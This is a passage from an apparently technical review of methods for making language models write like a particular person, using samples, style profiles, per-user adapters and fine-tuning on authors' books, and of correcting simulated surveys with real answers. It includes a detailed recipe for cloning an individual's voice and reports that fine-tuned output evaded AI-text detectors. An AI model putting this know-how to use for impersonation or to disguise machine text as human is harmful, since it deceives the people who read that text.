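These scores measure content more than voice. If Denise's real email turns down a shift because of her son's football match, a draft that mentions the match will score well even if it doesn't sound like her. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that ROUGE often misses subtle similarities, particularly in long texts, and uses a language model to score the output instead.

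A gain from retrieval may also have little to do with the person. Liu and colleagues replaced users' records with other people's records on similar subjects, and their overall quality score on LaMP fell only from 100 to 99.1. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the user's real answer by 0.041 per token, and the other people's records raised it by 0.024. So more than half of that benefit came from having relevant examples by anyone, presumably because a good headline shows a model how to write headlines. The control that swaps in Carol's samples would detect this.

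### Samples, a written profile or both

A long history takes up space in every prompt, so many systems have a model summarize it once and reuse the summary as a profile of the user. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared such profiles with each user's 15 most recent records. The table gives ROUGE-1 on LaMP's writing tasks, with the best of several profile methods in the middle column.

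| | No history | Best written profile | Raw records |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Paper titles | 0.441 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Tweets | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.542 |

Raw records did best on all three tasks, though only narrowly on two. On tagging films and predicting citations, the best profiles did slightly better than the raw records. Ju and colleagues explain that a profile preserves a person's interests but not their wording. For instance, a profile could record that Denise dislikes her managers without showing how she complains about them.

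Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, combined writing samples with a description of the person's style. Their method retrieves four of the person's texts and has a model fill in a form covering 28 aspects of style, including sentence length, hedging and typical endings. For most aspects, the form also has a field for habits to avoid. The model drafts a new text from the samples, then revises it twice using the samples and the form. On LongLaMP, this raised word-overlap scores by an average of 10% compared with using the samples alone. Using the form without the samples did worse in all 27 comparisons.

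A simpler version may give most of the benefit. One prompt shows the model the samples and tells it to identify the author's habits silently, write a draft and check the draft against the samples. This worked almost as well as the full method.

The explicit rules in the forms can help or mislead. One form correctly included a music reviewer's sign-off, "[2008 hyperbolium dot com]". Another, based on four impersonal abstracts, had a rule against the first person, but the author's next abstract used "we propose" and "we derive". Four texts are too few to tell a firm habit from a coincidence.

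In the persuasion task, adding a written summary to the retrieved discussions changed the scores by at most about half a point. A profile is therefore an optional addition to samples, and a poor replacement for them when the aim is to reproduce someone's wording.

### Four hundred everyday authors

Wang and colleagues used authorship software to test whether a model's texts seem to come from a particular person, which word overlap doesn't show. The test covered 150 email writers from the company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote about 40,000 texts from a summary and five randomly chosen samples.

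Four of the models also wrote every text from the summary alone, and the table averages their results. The first two columns show how often a verification model classified the imitation and the real text as having the same author. The other columns show how often an attribution model ranked the right author in its top five.

| | Same author: no samples | Same author: five samples | Top five: no samples | Top five: five samples | Top five: real texts |
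|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% | 90% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models do fairly well with structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The results without samples make this contrast less clear, since the news articles passed almost as often without samples as with them. Samples raised the pass rate about equally for emails (11 points) and blogs (10 points), but the blog imitations started from a much lower rate.

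The blog results also show that an imitation can resemble the right person's writing more than it does other people's and still not pass as that person's work. With samples, the attribution model ranked the right blogger in its top five of 100 candidates 40% of the time, but the verifier rejected about four in five of the same texts.

The authorship scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues gave three of the models two, four, six, eight or ten samples. A builder who already has five representative emails may therefore gain little by asking for five more.

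Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. The share with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blog posts. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range.

This seems to contradict Patel and colleagues, who found that relevant samples beat random ones in all 27 comparisons. But their scores increase with shared content, and relevant samples contain more of it. In the everyday-authors study, the summary supplied the content, so the samples were needed mainly for style. When Denise needs an email that depends on facts from earlier messages, a builder can retrieve those messages and add a varied set of her other emails for style.

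Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through the AI detector GPTZero. When the models had no writing samples, GPTZero classed fewer than 5% of any model's texts in any genre as human. With five samples, the figure ranged from 0% for GPT-4o-mini's news articles to 54% for Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails. Matching the samples to the length of the target text raised the average for forum posts from 11% to 52%. But it also lowered the share of those posts that were closest to the right author's style profile, from 72% to 57%.

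### Newer models and copied sentences

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B write as 50 bloggers and used LUAR to compare the results with the bloggers' real posts. LUAR, an authorship model trained on Reddit posts, gives higher similarity scores to texts that are likely to share an author.

| Compared with a blogger's real posts | Similarity |
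|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Model with five samples | 0.508 |
| Model with a written style profile | 0.502 |
| Model with samples, style statistics and contrasting samples by others | 0.494 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.484 |

All four versions of the model wrote less like the blogger than a random other blogger did, and the differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. The personal information still had some effect, because the texts were slightly more similar to the intended blogger's posts (0.497) than to another blogger's (0.459). A second model, GLM-4 32B, also wrote less like the blogger than a random other blogger did, whichever method was used.

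A language model judge gave a different ranking. Sawant had it list five style traits for each blogger and check the new texts for them. Texts written from a profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. The profile and the judge's list both come from asking a model to describe the samples, so this score mostly measures how well the writing model follows such a description. A builder who has a model write Denise's profile and then asks a model whether the drafts fit could likewise mistake a draft that follows the profile for one that sounds like Denise.

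Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2. Each model received three product reviews by one person and wrote a review of something else in that person's style. Each of the 100 reviewers had an unusually consistent style, so LUAR would attribute any two of that reviewer's texts to the same author.

By the same standard, 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and none for the other three. But Gemini had copied much of its text. On average, each of its reviews contained more than three sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. In one near-copy, the reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Telling the models not to copy reduced copying by GPT 5.2 Pro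 and Grok but made little difference to Gemini.

Some repetition is part of a person's style. The reviewers repeated 58 whole sentences between two sets of their own reviews, and most of the models reused phrases less than the reviewers did. A builder can measure how often Denise repeats herself and treat a much higher rate in the model's drafts as copying. Copying can also make a draft wrong, for instance if it repeats a line from an old email saying she was free on Friday.

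Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that person's reviews were more alike. An unusual style made no reliable difference. If Denise writes differently to friends and to managers, two separate sets of samples may therefore work better than a mixture.

Sawant's results and those of Gupta and Ishihara both depend on LUAR, which may respond to machine-like features that a human reader would ignore. The results are strong evidence that software can tell the texts apart, but weaker evidence about what Denise's friends would notice.

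### Learning from failed attempts

An ordinary prompt shows the model what the person wrote, but not how the model's own version would differ. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) add this comparison to the prompt, without changing the model's weights, in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*.

For Denise, the procedure would start with about seven of her texts and a description of the task each one answered. The builder hides one text, such as the message about the shifts, and gives the model its task and some of the other texts. The model writes its own version, perhaps the one that ends in "lol". The builder then shows it Denise's real message, and the model explains the differences, for example that she doesn't use capital letters or announce her jokes. If the attempt isn't close enough, the builder adds it and the explanation to the prompt as an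 example of what to avoid. The builder repeats this with each text in turn, for four rounds, and keeps the version of the prompt that does best on two further texts.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who had written either student emails and essays or news articles. GPT-4o compared the model's text with the person's real text and picked the one closer in style to five other texts by that person. A score of 50% would mean that it picked the two equally often.

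| Share of comparisons won against the real text | Emails and essays | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, samples only | 21% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, Trial-Error-Explain | 31% | 28% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, samples only | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Trial-Error-Explain | 54.5% | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from the explanations. Without them, Claude's score on emails and essays fell from 54.5% to 46%. The method also made GPT-4o use fewer formal words such as "additionally" and more casual ones such as "honestly". GPT-4o did worse with a prompt developed for Claude than with samples alone, so each model needed a prompt developed from its own mistakes. Smaller models tended to imitate the bad examples.

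A judge that looks for typical features may prefer a text that exaggerates them, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude writes more like these people than they do. A language-model judge also helped choose the best prompt, which favours the method in the final test. Cho and colleagues kept only the authors whom their judge recognized most reliably. They did not measure the results with LUAR, so it is unclear whether the method would close the gap that Sawant found.

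### When people edit the draft themselves

Denise could also correct the draft herself. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people do this with texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they listed the details to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it until it sounded like them. The model saw none of their earlier writing.

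People removed dashes, switched to British spelling, and replaced "assistance" with "help". One changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Measured with LUAR, the edits moved the drafts towards the person's style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the model's by 0.41. They also brought each draft closer to its editor's style than to other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the text sound generally human.

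But the edited texts kept much of the model's style. They were still far more similar to the model's writing than to the editor's unassisted writing, with a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more similar to other people's edited texts than to the editor's unassisted writing.

The participants did not seem to notice, since they rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style matters. LUAR may measure features that people don't consider part of their style. It also compared the edited texts with only two unassisted texts per person, both written for different tasks, so it may have underestimated how well the edits worked.

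Denise's approval is a good reason to send an email, but it is weaker evidence that the email matches how she writes. A builder can check that only against texts she wrote without help. If model drafts that she has edited are added to the store of samples, later searches will return texts that still carry much of the model's style, and the system will increasingly imitate itself. A builder can prevent this by labelling those drafts and leaving them out of the search.

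## Training the model on one person

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike adding samples to the prompt or editing the draft. After training on Denise's messages, a model should assign her way of writing a higher probability than its default style, even if the prompt contains none of her texts. The most striking results come from models trained on the complete works of famous authors. Tests on ordinary people show smaller gains, and a model that has learned someone's texts doesn't necessarily answer questions as that person would.

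### From texts to a trained model

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors. Their procedure would work in much the same way for a folder of emails:

1. Collect and divide the texts. The researchers bought the authors' e-books, converted them to plain text and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words that make sense on their own. Short passages give the model more varied examples than whole chapters do.
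2. Turn each passage into a pair of instruction and answer. GPT-4o described what happens in the passage. The instruction asks for a passage of a certain length with that content, in the author's style, and the answer is the author's real passage. This technique is called instruction back-translation, because the instruction comes from the answer.
3. Train the model to produce the answers. It went through the pairs once for four authors with a lot of text and three times for the others.
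4. Generate new text from an instruction that describes new content.
5. Check the result. The researchers looked for copied phrases and generated a new version if they found any, or if the text left out part of the content. GPT-4o then corrected grammar and inconsistencies.

For Denise, one instruction might be "Tell a friend that twelve-hour shifts are back, that you like the extra day off and that you may change your mind by the end of a shift." The answer is the message she really sent. Training lowers the loss

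loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the instruction and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of her message. The loss falls as the model gives her actual words a higher probability. Because the instruction supplies the content in neutral prose, what remains for the model to learn is mostly how she would put it. If the instruction already contains her phrases, the model can lower its loss by copying them instead.

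If the person is a published author, the check for copying has to cover more than the training texts. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, which the models had apparently memorised in pre-training. With Denise, the greater risk is that the model repeats something private, such as a friend's diagnosis, in a message to her manager.

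### Small adapters

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a company can't easily store a complete copy for every user. Most work on personal models therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. With an adapter, its output becomes

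*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

Matrix *A* has *r* rows and condenses the input to *r* numbers. Matrix *B* has *r* columns and expands those numbers into a change to the layer's output. The rank *r* is small, often 8 or 16, so the adapter can push the output in only a few directions. If *W* turns *d*_in numbers into *d*_out numbers, then

trainable parameters = *r* × (*d*_in + *d*_out)

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Adapting 64 such matrices takes 4.19 million parameters. Each user's adapter had the same number of parameters in the tests Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter of this size takes up 8.4 megabytes.

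Denise and Carol can share the base model and have an adapter each. The service switches between users by swapping *B* and *A*, as *User-Specific Dialogue Generation with User Profile-Aware Pre-Training Model and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes. An adapter's small size also protects the model's existing abilities. *IMPersona* (2025), which trained models to imitate individuals' chat messages, used adapters because they preserved the models' ability to hold a conversation. Models that had all their weights retrained changed the subject at random more often, although this was observed informally, not measured.

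### Novelists, trained writers and GPT-4o

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether a model could imitate an author better than a skilled human. They chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words, working from 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content.

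GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt. A fine-tuned GPT-4o also wrote one passage for each of the 30 living authors. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's real passage. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

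The table gives the probability that a reader chose the AI text, with the study's odds ratio in brackets. The study reports the probabilities for the fine-tuned models, and those for prompting are calculated from its odds ratios.

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
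| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text 74% of the time, the first odds are 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, the second are 0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35, and the ratio is about 8. So an odds ratio of 8.16 means that trained writers chose the AI text about three times as often as the human text, not eight times.

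Still, the reversal is large, and it is clearest for style, which matters most for imitation. The trained writers' judgements are also more informative than the general readers'. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the writers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, and the general readers' from 0.08 to 0.26.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that a machine wrote the text. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30). GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, trained writers tended to reject those that Pangram rated as most machine-like, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. Among the fine-tuned texts, clichés accounted for 1.3%, which could be due to chance.

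Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Haruki Murakami's model was trained on 22 books and Tony Tulathimutte's on two, but across the 30 authors the size of the training set had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI text. This doesn't show that a few emails would be enough, because even two books contain far more text than most prompts. Each author's score also comes from a single generated passage, so a modest effect of training set size could easily have gone unnoticed.

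The companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), is closer to a second look at the same comparison between human and AI text than to an independent replication. It used the same group of trained writers, 131 lay judges and a majority vote for each pair. When the models were prompted, the experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI text in 62.2%. For style, they preferred the human text in 72.0% of comparisons with prompting and the AI text in 81.1% after fine-tuning.

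In interviews afterwards, some of the writers questioned their own standards. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. This concern applies more to the quality ratings than to the style ratings, because the judges could see the author's real passage when rating style.

### What changed besides the training

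Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens of the author's work as the prompt did. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gain came from changing the weights or from using much more text. This distinction matters a great deal to someone with only five emails, because fine-tuning on them would give the model no more text than putting them in the prompt, though it hardly matters to a builder who has the books and wants the best result.

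The two conditions differ in other ways too:

- The prompted texts came from three models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o.
- The prompted texts covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones 30. This probably explains little, since the AI text's win rate for style rose by a median of 34 percentage points when the researchers compared the same 30 authors.
- The fine-tuned texts had a correction pass by GPT-4o, and the researchers replaced texts that left out part of the content. The description of the prompted condition mentions neither step.
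- The prompt may not have been the best possible. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation by prompting worked best with five excerpts per author and did not improve with up to 20, the number that Chakrabarty and colleagues used.

The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the wrong author. Such a model might lose many of the same clichés, since training on any good novelist's books would make it write less like an assistant. If a copy of GPT-4o trained on Atwood's novels also beat the human imitations of Rushdie, part of the gain would not be specific to Rushdie. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because readers compared the texts with the author's own passage, but how much of it is specific to the author remains unknown.

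The model competed against trained writers imitating the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the authors' own passages because readers could have recognised them or found them online. The model may therefore imitate an author better than a talented graduate student who has read 20 excerpts, yet still be easy to tell apart from the real author. The studies did not use authorship verification, so they don't show whether fine-tuning closes the gap that *PersonalBench* found between prompted models and real bloggers.

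These authors are also a favourable test case because they have distinctive styles and professional editors, and because fine-tuning may partly have brought out what GPT-4o had already learned from their books.

### One adapter for each user

Many ordinary people have little text to train on. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their test of 400 everyday authors because, they argue, real users typically provide too few samples for it. But some people have much more text. If Denise has kept ten thousand emails averaging 50 words each, she has 500,000 words, about as many as six long novels.

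Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced training one adapter per user. They first used other people's data to train Llama 2 7B on each of seven LaMP tasks. They then trained a personal adapter for each test user on that user's history alone. Where the history didn't match the task, as with tweets that had no plain version to rewrite, they trained the adapter to predict the next token of the user's texts.

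For each task, the test users were the 100 with the longest histories. They averaged 270 headlines, 443 paper titles or 121 tweets. The table compares their adapters with retrieval of four records, using ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the person's real text).

| | No personal data | Retrieval | Adapter | Adapter and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
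| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Paper titles were the only task on which an adapter alone beat retrieval. Using both was best on all three tasks, although for headlines the adapter added just 0.001 to retrieval's score. Adapters helped more with choosing an answer than with writing text. For film tags, accuracy rose from 47.8% without personal data to 60.0% with an adapter, 62.2% with retrieval and 64.5% with both.

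Tan and colleagues expected adapters to have an advantage when nothing in the person's history resembles the new task, since retrieval can then find only irrelevant texts. They tested this by restricting each history to the 100 records least similar to the task. For paper titles, retrieval of one record fell to 0.475, no better than having no personal data, while the adapter still scored 0.493. But for tweets, retrieval scored 0.543 and the adapter 0.528, so even a poorly matched example in the prompt helped more than training.

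For Denise, this suggests keeping retrieval even after training. Her adapter could reproduce her usual punctuation and tone across emails, while the prompt supplies facts and phrases she used on a similar occasion.

### How much of an adapter is personal?

An adapter trained only on Denise's data may still learn mostly things that apply to everyone, such as how long an email usually is. Sui and colleagues tested this by comparing the adapters of many users. They found the 32 directions in which one group's adapters changed the model's outputs most, then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along the same directions. The share was 54% to 68%, depending on the task, compared with under 1% for 32 random directions.

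So more than half of what these personal adapters changed was common to other people. Some of the rest will be noise from training on a small history, rather than personality.

Several newer methods store the part common to all users once. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses a network to generate an adapter from a user's profile and history, without training for that user. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) instead describes each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts one adapter shared by all users. A separate encoder computes the embedding from a few of the user's interactions.

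Sui and colleagues' own method, LINEUP, trains a bank of 32 small components on many users. For a new user, it picks candidate components based on the user's history and weights them based on the current request. It then trains only eight numbers for that user, which control a further correction to the model's internal state. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for the same base model and three writing tasks as before.

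| | News headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| Trained on other users | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Trained on other users, with retrieval | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| Generated adapter | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| One trained adapter per user | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| LINEUP | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP did best on all three writing tasks and on the study's three other LaMP tasks. Personal adapters also beat retrieval on all three writing tasks, which they had not done in Tan and colleagues' results. The retrieval scores in the two studies are nearly identical, so the difference comes from the adapters, perhaps from how the researchers trained them. Retrieval was still more accurate at sorting news articles into categories, at 81.7% compared with 80.1% for personal adapters.

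Most of LINEUP's personal information comes from the choice of components. When Sui and colleagues gave each user a random set of candidates, the score for paper titles fell to 0.492. The properly chosen components scored 0.549 without the eight numbers, and the whole correction, including those numbers, raised the score to 0.564.

Shared components help most when a person has almost no history. When each user had only one record, LINEUP classified 80.6% of news articles correctly. Personal adapters classified 79.3% correctly, one percentage point more than the model with no personal data.

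The storage savings matter only to a service with many users. Each additional person takes up 16 bytes in LINEUP and 8.4 megabytes with a personal adapter, but the shared bank is so large that LINEUP needs less total storage only when there are at least 17 users. An ordinary adapter is simpler for someone who wants to imitate only Denise, because training the bank also requires data from many other people.

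Word overlap is a weak test of voice, and LaMP's headlines and titles leave little room for personal style. An adapter that raises the overlap score on paper titles by 0.04 might help much more or much less with imitating how Denise complains about her shifts.

### Fitting someone's texts without matching their answers

A direct way to find out whether an adapter has learned something about one person is to test it on other people's texts. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, did this with 150 volunteers who had shared their Google search histories. The researchers downloaded the web pages that each person had visited and trained one adapter per person on those pages, using Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. They kept some pages out of the training and calculated

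personal gain = improvement on the person's own unseen pages − average improvement on other people's unseen pages

where improvement is the drop in loss per token compared with the model without an adapter. An adapter improved predictions of its own person's pages by 0.380 and of other people's by 0.273. The personal gain was therefore 0.107, or 28% of the total. In other words, nearly three quarters of the improvement would also have helped with a stranger's pages. The personal part was reliable, and it tended to be larger for people with more text.

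The volunteers had also answered 36 multiple-choice general knowledge questions. Adding a person's adapter did not make the model more likely to choose that person's answers, including the wrong ones, as it should have if the adapter captured what the person knows. The model's first choice matched the person's answer on 33.7% of questions without an adapter and 32.9% with one, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures use the researchers' preferred scoring method, which corrects for answer options that sound likely whatever the question. Without that correction, the match rose from 27.1% to 32.1%, but the researchers attribute the gain to such options and not to the individual.

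The adapters did make the model more knowledgeable. The right option became more probable on questions that people had answered correctly, but the probability of the option they chose fell from 27.4% to 23.0% on questions they had got wrong. The training therefore moved the model away from the mistakes that distinguished one person from another. Adding retrieval from the same web pages made almost no difference.

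One explanation is that people forget much of what they read, while the adapter learned from all of it. The model's size may also have limited the result. Even with adapters, the model answered far fewer questions correctly than the volunteers, who got about 65% right. The web pages someone visits are mostly written by other people, so this doesn't test how well a model imitates that person's style. Denise's emails would be better evidence of what she thinks and how she writes.

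The testing method carries over well, though. A builder can train an adapter on Denise's emails and measure how much it improves predictions of her unseen emails and of Carol's. If the improvement is the same for both, the adapter has learned how nurses write emails. If it is larger for Denise, the adapter has learned something about her, but the builder must still test separately whether it answers questions as she would.

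### Training on many people's answers

Fine-tuning a model on many people to make it more human is different from training it to imitate one person. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on tasks that were not in its training data. The training improved its predictions of people's responses, with an average effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.28. They measured a smaller average loss, 0.11, when developers turn a base model into an assistant, so training on human choices can more than offset the loss from assistant training.

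Centaur learns how people tend to behave in experiments, such as how they trade risk against reward. Every user gets the same weights, so the model can't distinguish Denise from Carol unless the prompt includes personal information. The same would be true of a model trained on survey answers or the results of social-science experiments.

In the LaMP results, training on other users raised the score for paper titles from 0.156 to 0.477, probably mainly because the original model didn't know what kind of answer the task required. Adding a personal adapter raised the score by another 0.058. A company that compared its personalised model only with the original would credit the person's data with the whole improvement, although most of it came from training on other users. *Fints* (2025) also distinguishes methods that train one adapter for all users from methods that train one for each user.

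Training on many people can indirectly help a model imitate one person, by teaching it to make better use of a record of that person's answers in its prompt. Each training example would then have to include a person's earlier answers as well as the answer to predict. Centaur's training data roughly fits this description, since each transcript follows one participant's choices in order. This makes it more plausible that Centaur could predict one participant's successive choices in an experiment than Denise's view of a staffing law.

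The gain has not yet appeared for individuals outside such experiments. In the Columbia studies, neither Centaur nor the specially trained GPT-4.1 beat the ordinary GPT-4.1. Some training data can also make personas less varied, as happened with the role-play models trained on fictional characters.

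## Choosing a method and testing it before use

The choice of method depends on what the output is for. A short description is enough for some purposes, so a builder who has Denise's survey answers, her emails and the money to fine-tune a model may not need all three.

### Start from the purpose

| Purpose | Is a short description enough? | What to collect | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, trying out a questionnaire, finding ideas | Usually | Nothing about real individuals | Varied personas |
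| An estimate for a population | Only with a correction | Real answers from a random sample | Simulate everyone, then correct the average |
| A comparison of groups | Only with a correction for each group | Real answers from every group | Correct each group separately |
| A prediction for one person | Only if people who fit the description nearly all agree | The person's answers or an interview on the same subject | The record in the prompt |
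| Prose in one person's voice | No | Varied texts that the person wrote without help | Samples in the prompt, or fine-tuning if there is a lot of text |

Role-play demands the least because nobody relies on the exact answers. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) consider interactive games the most suitable use. They accept exploratory work if the pattern holds when the wording, random seed and model change. They regard precise forecasts, such as those of election results, as unsupported.

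For the other purposes, a builder can consider how much the description already determines the answer. In Verasight's data, party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in approval of the president, and its simulated poll missed the real approval figure by only 2.1 points. But pollsters ask that question constantly, so short descriptions work best on questions that a builder has little need to simulate.

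### Correcting a population estimate with real answers

Adding simulated people doesn't correct a model's mistakes. When Verasight increased its simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A small number of real answers to the same question can reduce the error much more.

Suppose a nurses' union knows the age, job and region of 10,200 members. It surveys 200 of them at random, and a model answers for all 10,200. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the corrected mean as

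corrected mean = (*λ*/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ⱼ − *λm*ⱼ)

The first sum covers the simulated answers *m* of the *N* = 10,000 members the union did not survey. The second covers the *n* = 200 members it did survey and includes their real answers *h*. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulation gets.

On a 7-point question, the simulated answers average 5.0 for the 10,000 people and 5.1 for the 200, whose real answers average 4.3. The model's average is 0.8 too high for the 200, so with *λ* = 1 the formula subtracts 0.8 from its average for the 10,000, giving 5.0 + (4.3 − 5.1) = 4.2. With *λ* = 0.2, the corrected mean is 0.2 × 5.0 + (4.3 − 0.2 × 5.1) = 4.28. With *λ* = 0, it is 4.3, the average of the real answers.

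Krsteski and colleagues tested this on questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, with 100 human answers each. Four ways of simulating the answers had average errors of 35% to 86% without correction and 3% to 5% with it. Most of the improvement came from the human answers, since a random sample of 100 has no systematic error and the best *λ* averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. The simulation improved precision by as much as having 1% to 14% more respondents would. When the researchers divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 80% used for correction.

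A study from September 2026 shows why the gain is so small. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate as

maximum reduction = *ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

where *ρ* is the correlation across people between real and simulated answers. If *ρ* is 0.2, the union's 10,000 simulated members reduce the variance by 3.9%, so its survey of 200 becomes as precise as a survey of 208. With a *ρ* of 0.6, it would be as precise as a survey of 309.

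Wang and colleagues say twins can substitute for human measurement only if a smaller human sample plus twins is at least as precise as the full human sample. They applied this standard to 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data, as if each study had recruited only 90% of its participants. To make up for the missing 10%, the correlation between twins and humans would have to be about 0.32, but the highest in any experiment was 0.26. In 500 attempts per experiment, the twins never made up the shortfall.

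The correction also fails if the people who answer the survey differ from those who don't in ways the builder can't observe. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated a survey in which people's willingness to respond depended on their answer. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Their version of the correction needs a list of everyone invited, including those who declined, and suppliers usually don't provide one when they sell a panel of 200 volunteers.

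### Comparing groups

An overall average can be nearly right while the estimates for the groups within it are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Verasight's average error was 6.6 points overall but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Applying the same correction to everyone doesn't solve this. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues found that a single correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A builder therefore needs real answers from every group that matters to the decision.

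Tigre and Souto decide separately for each group whether to trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it. They calculate a slope, which is how much real answers rise on average when simulated answers rise by one point, and accept the simulation if the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5. In their invented example of a 200-person survey, young urban women have a slope of 1.12, so the simulation passes for them. Older rural women have a slope of 0.48, so the company should rely on its real survey for them.

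The slope equals the correlation divided by the spread ratio, so twins that barely vary can pass by accident. If the correlation and the spread ratio are both 0.2, the slope is 1, the ideal value, even though the twins contain little information about individuals.

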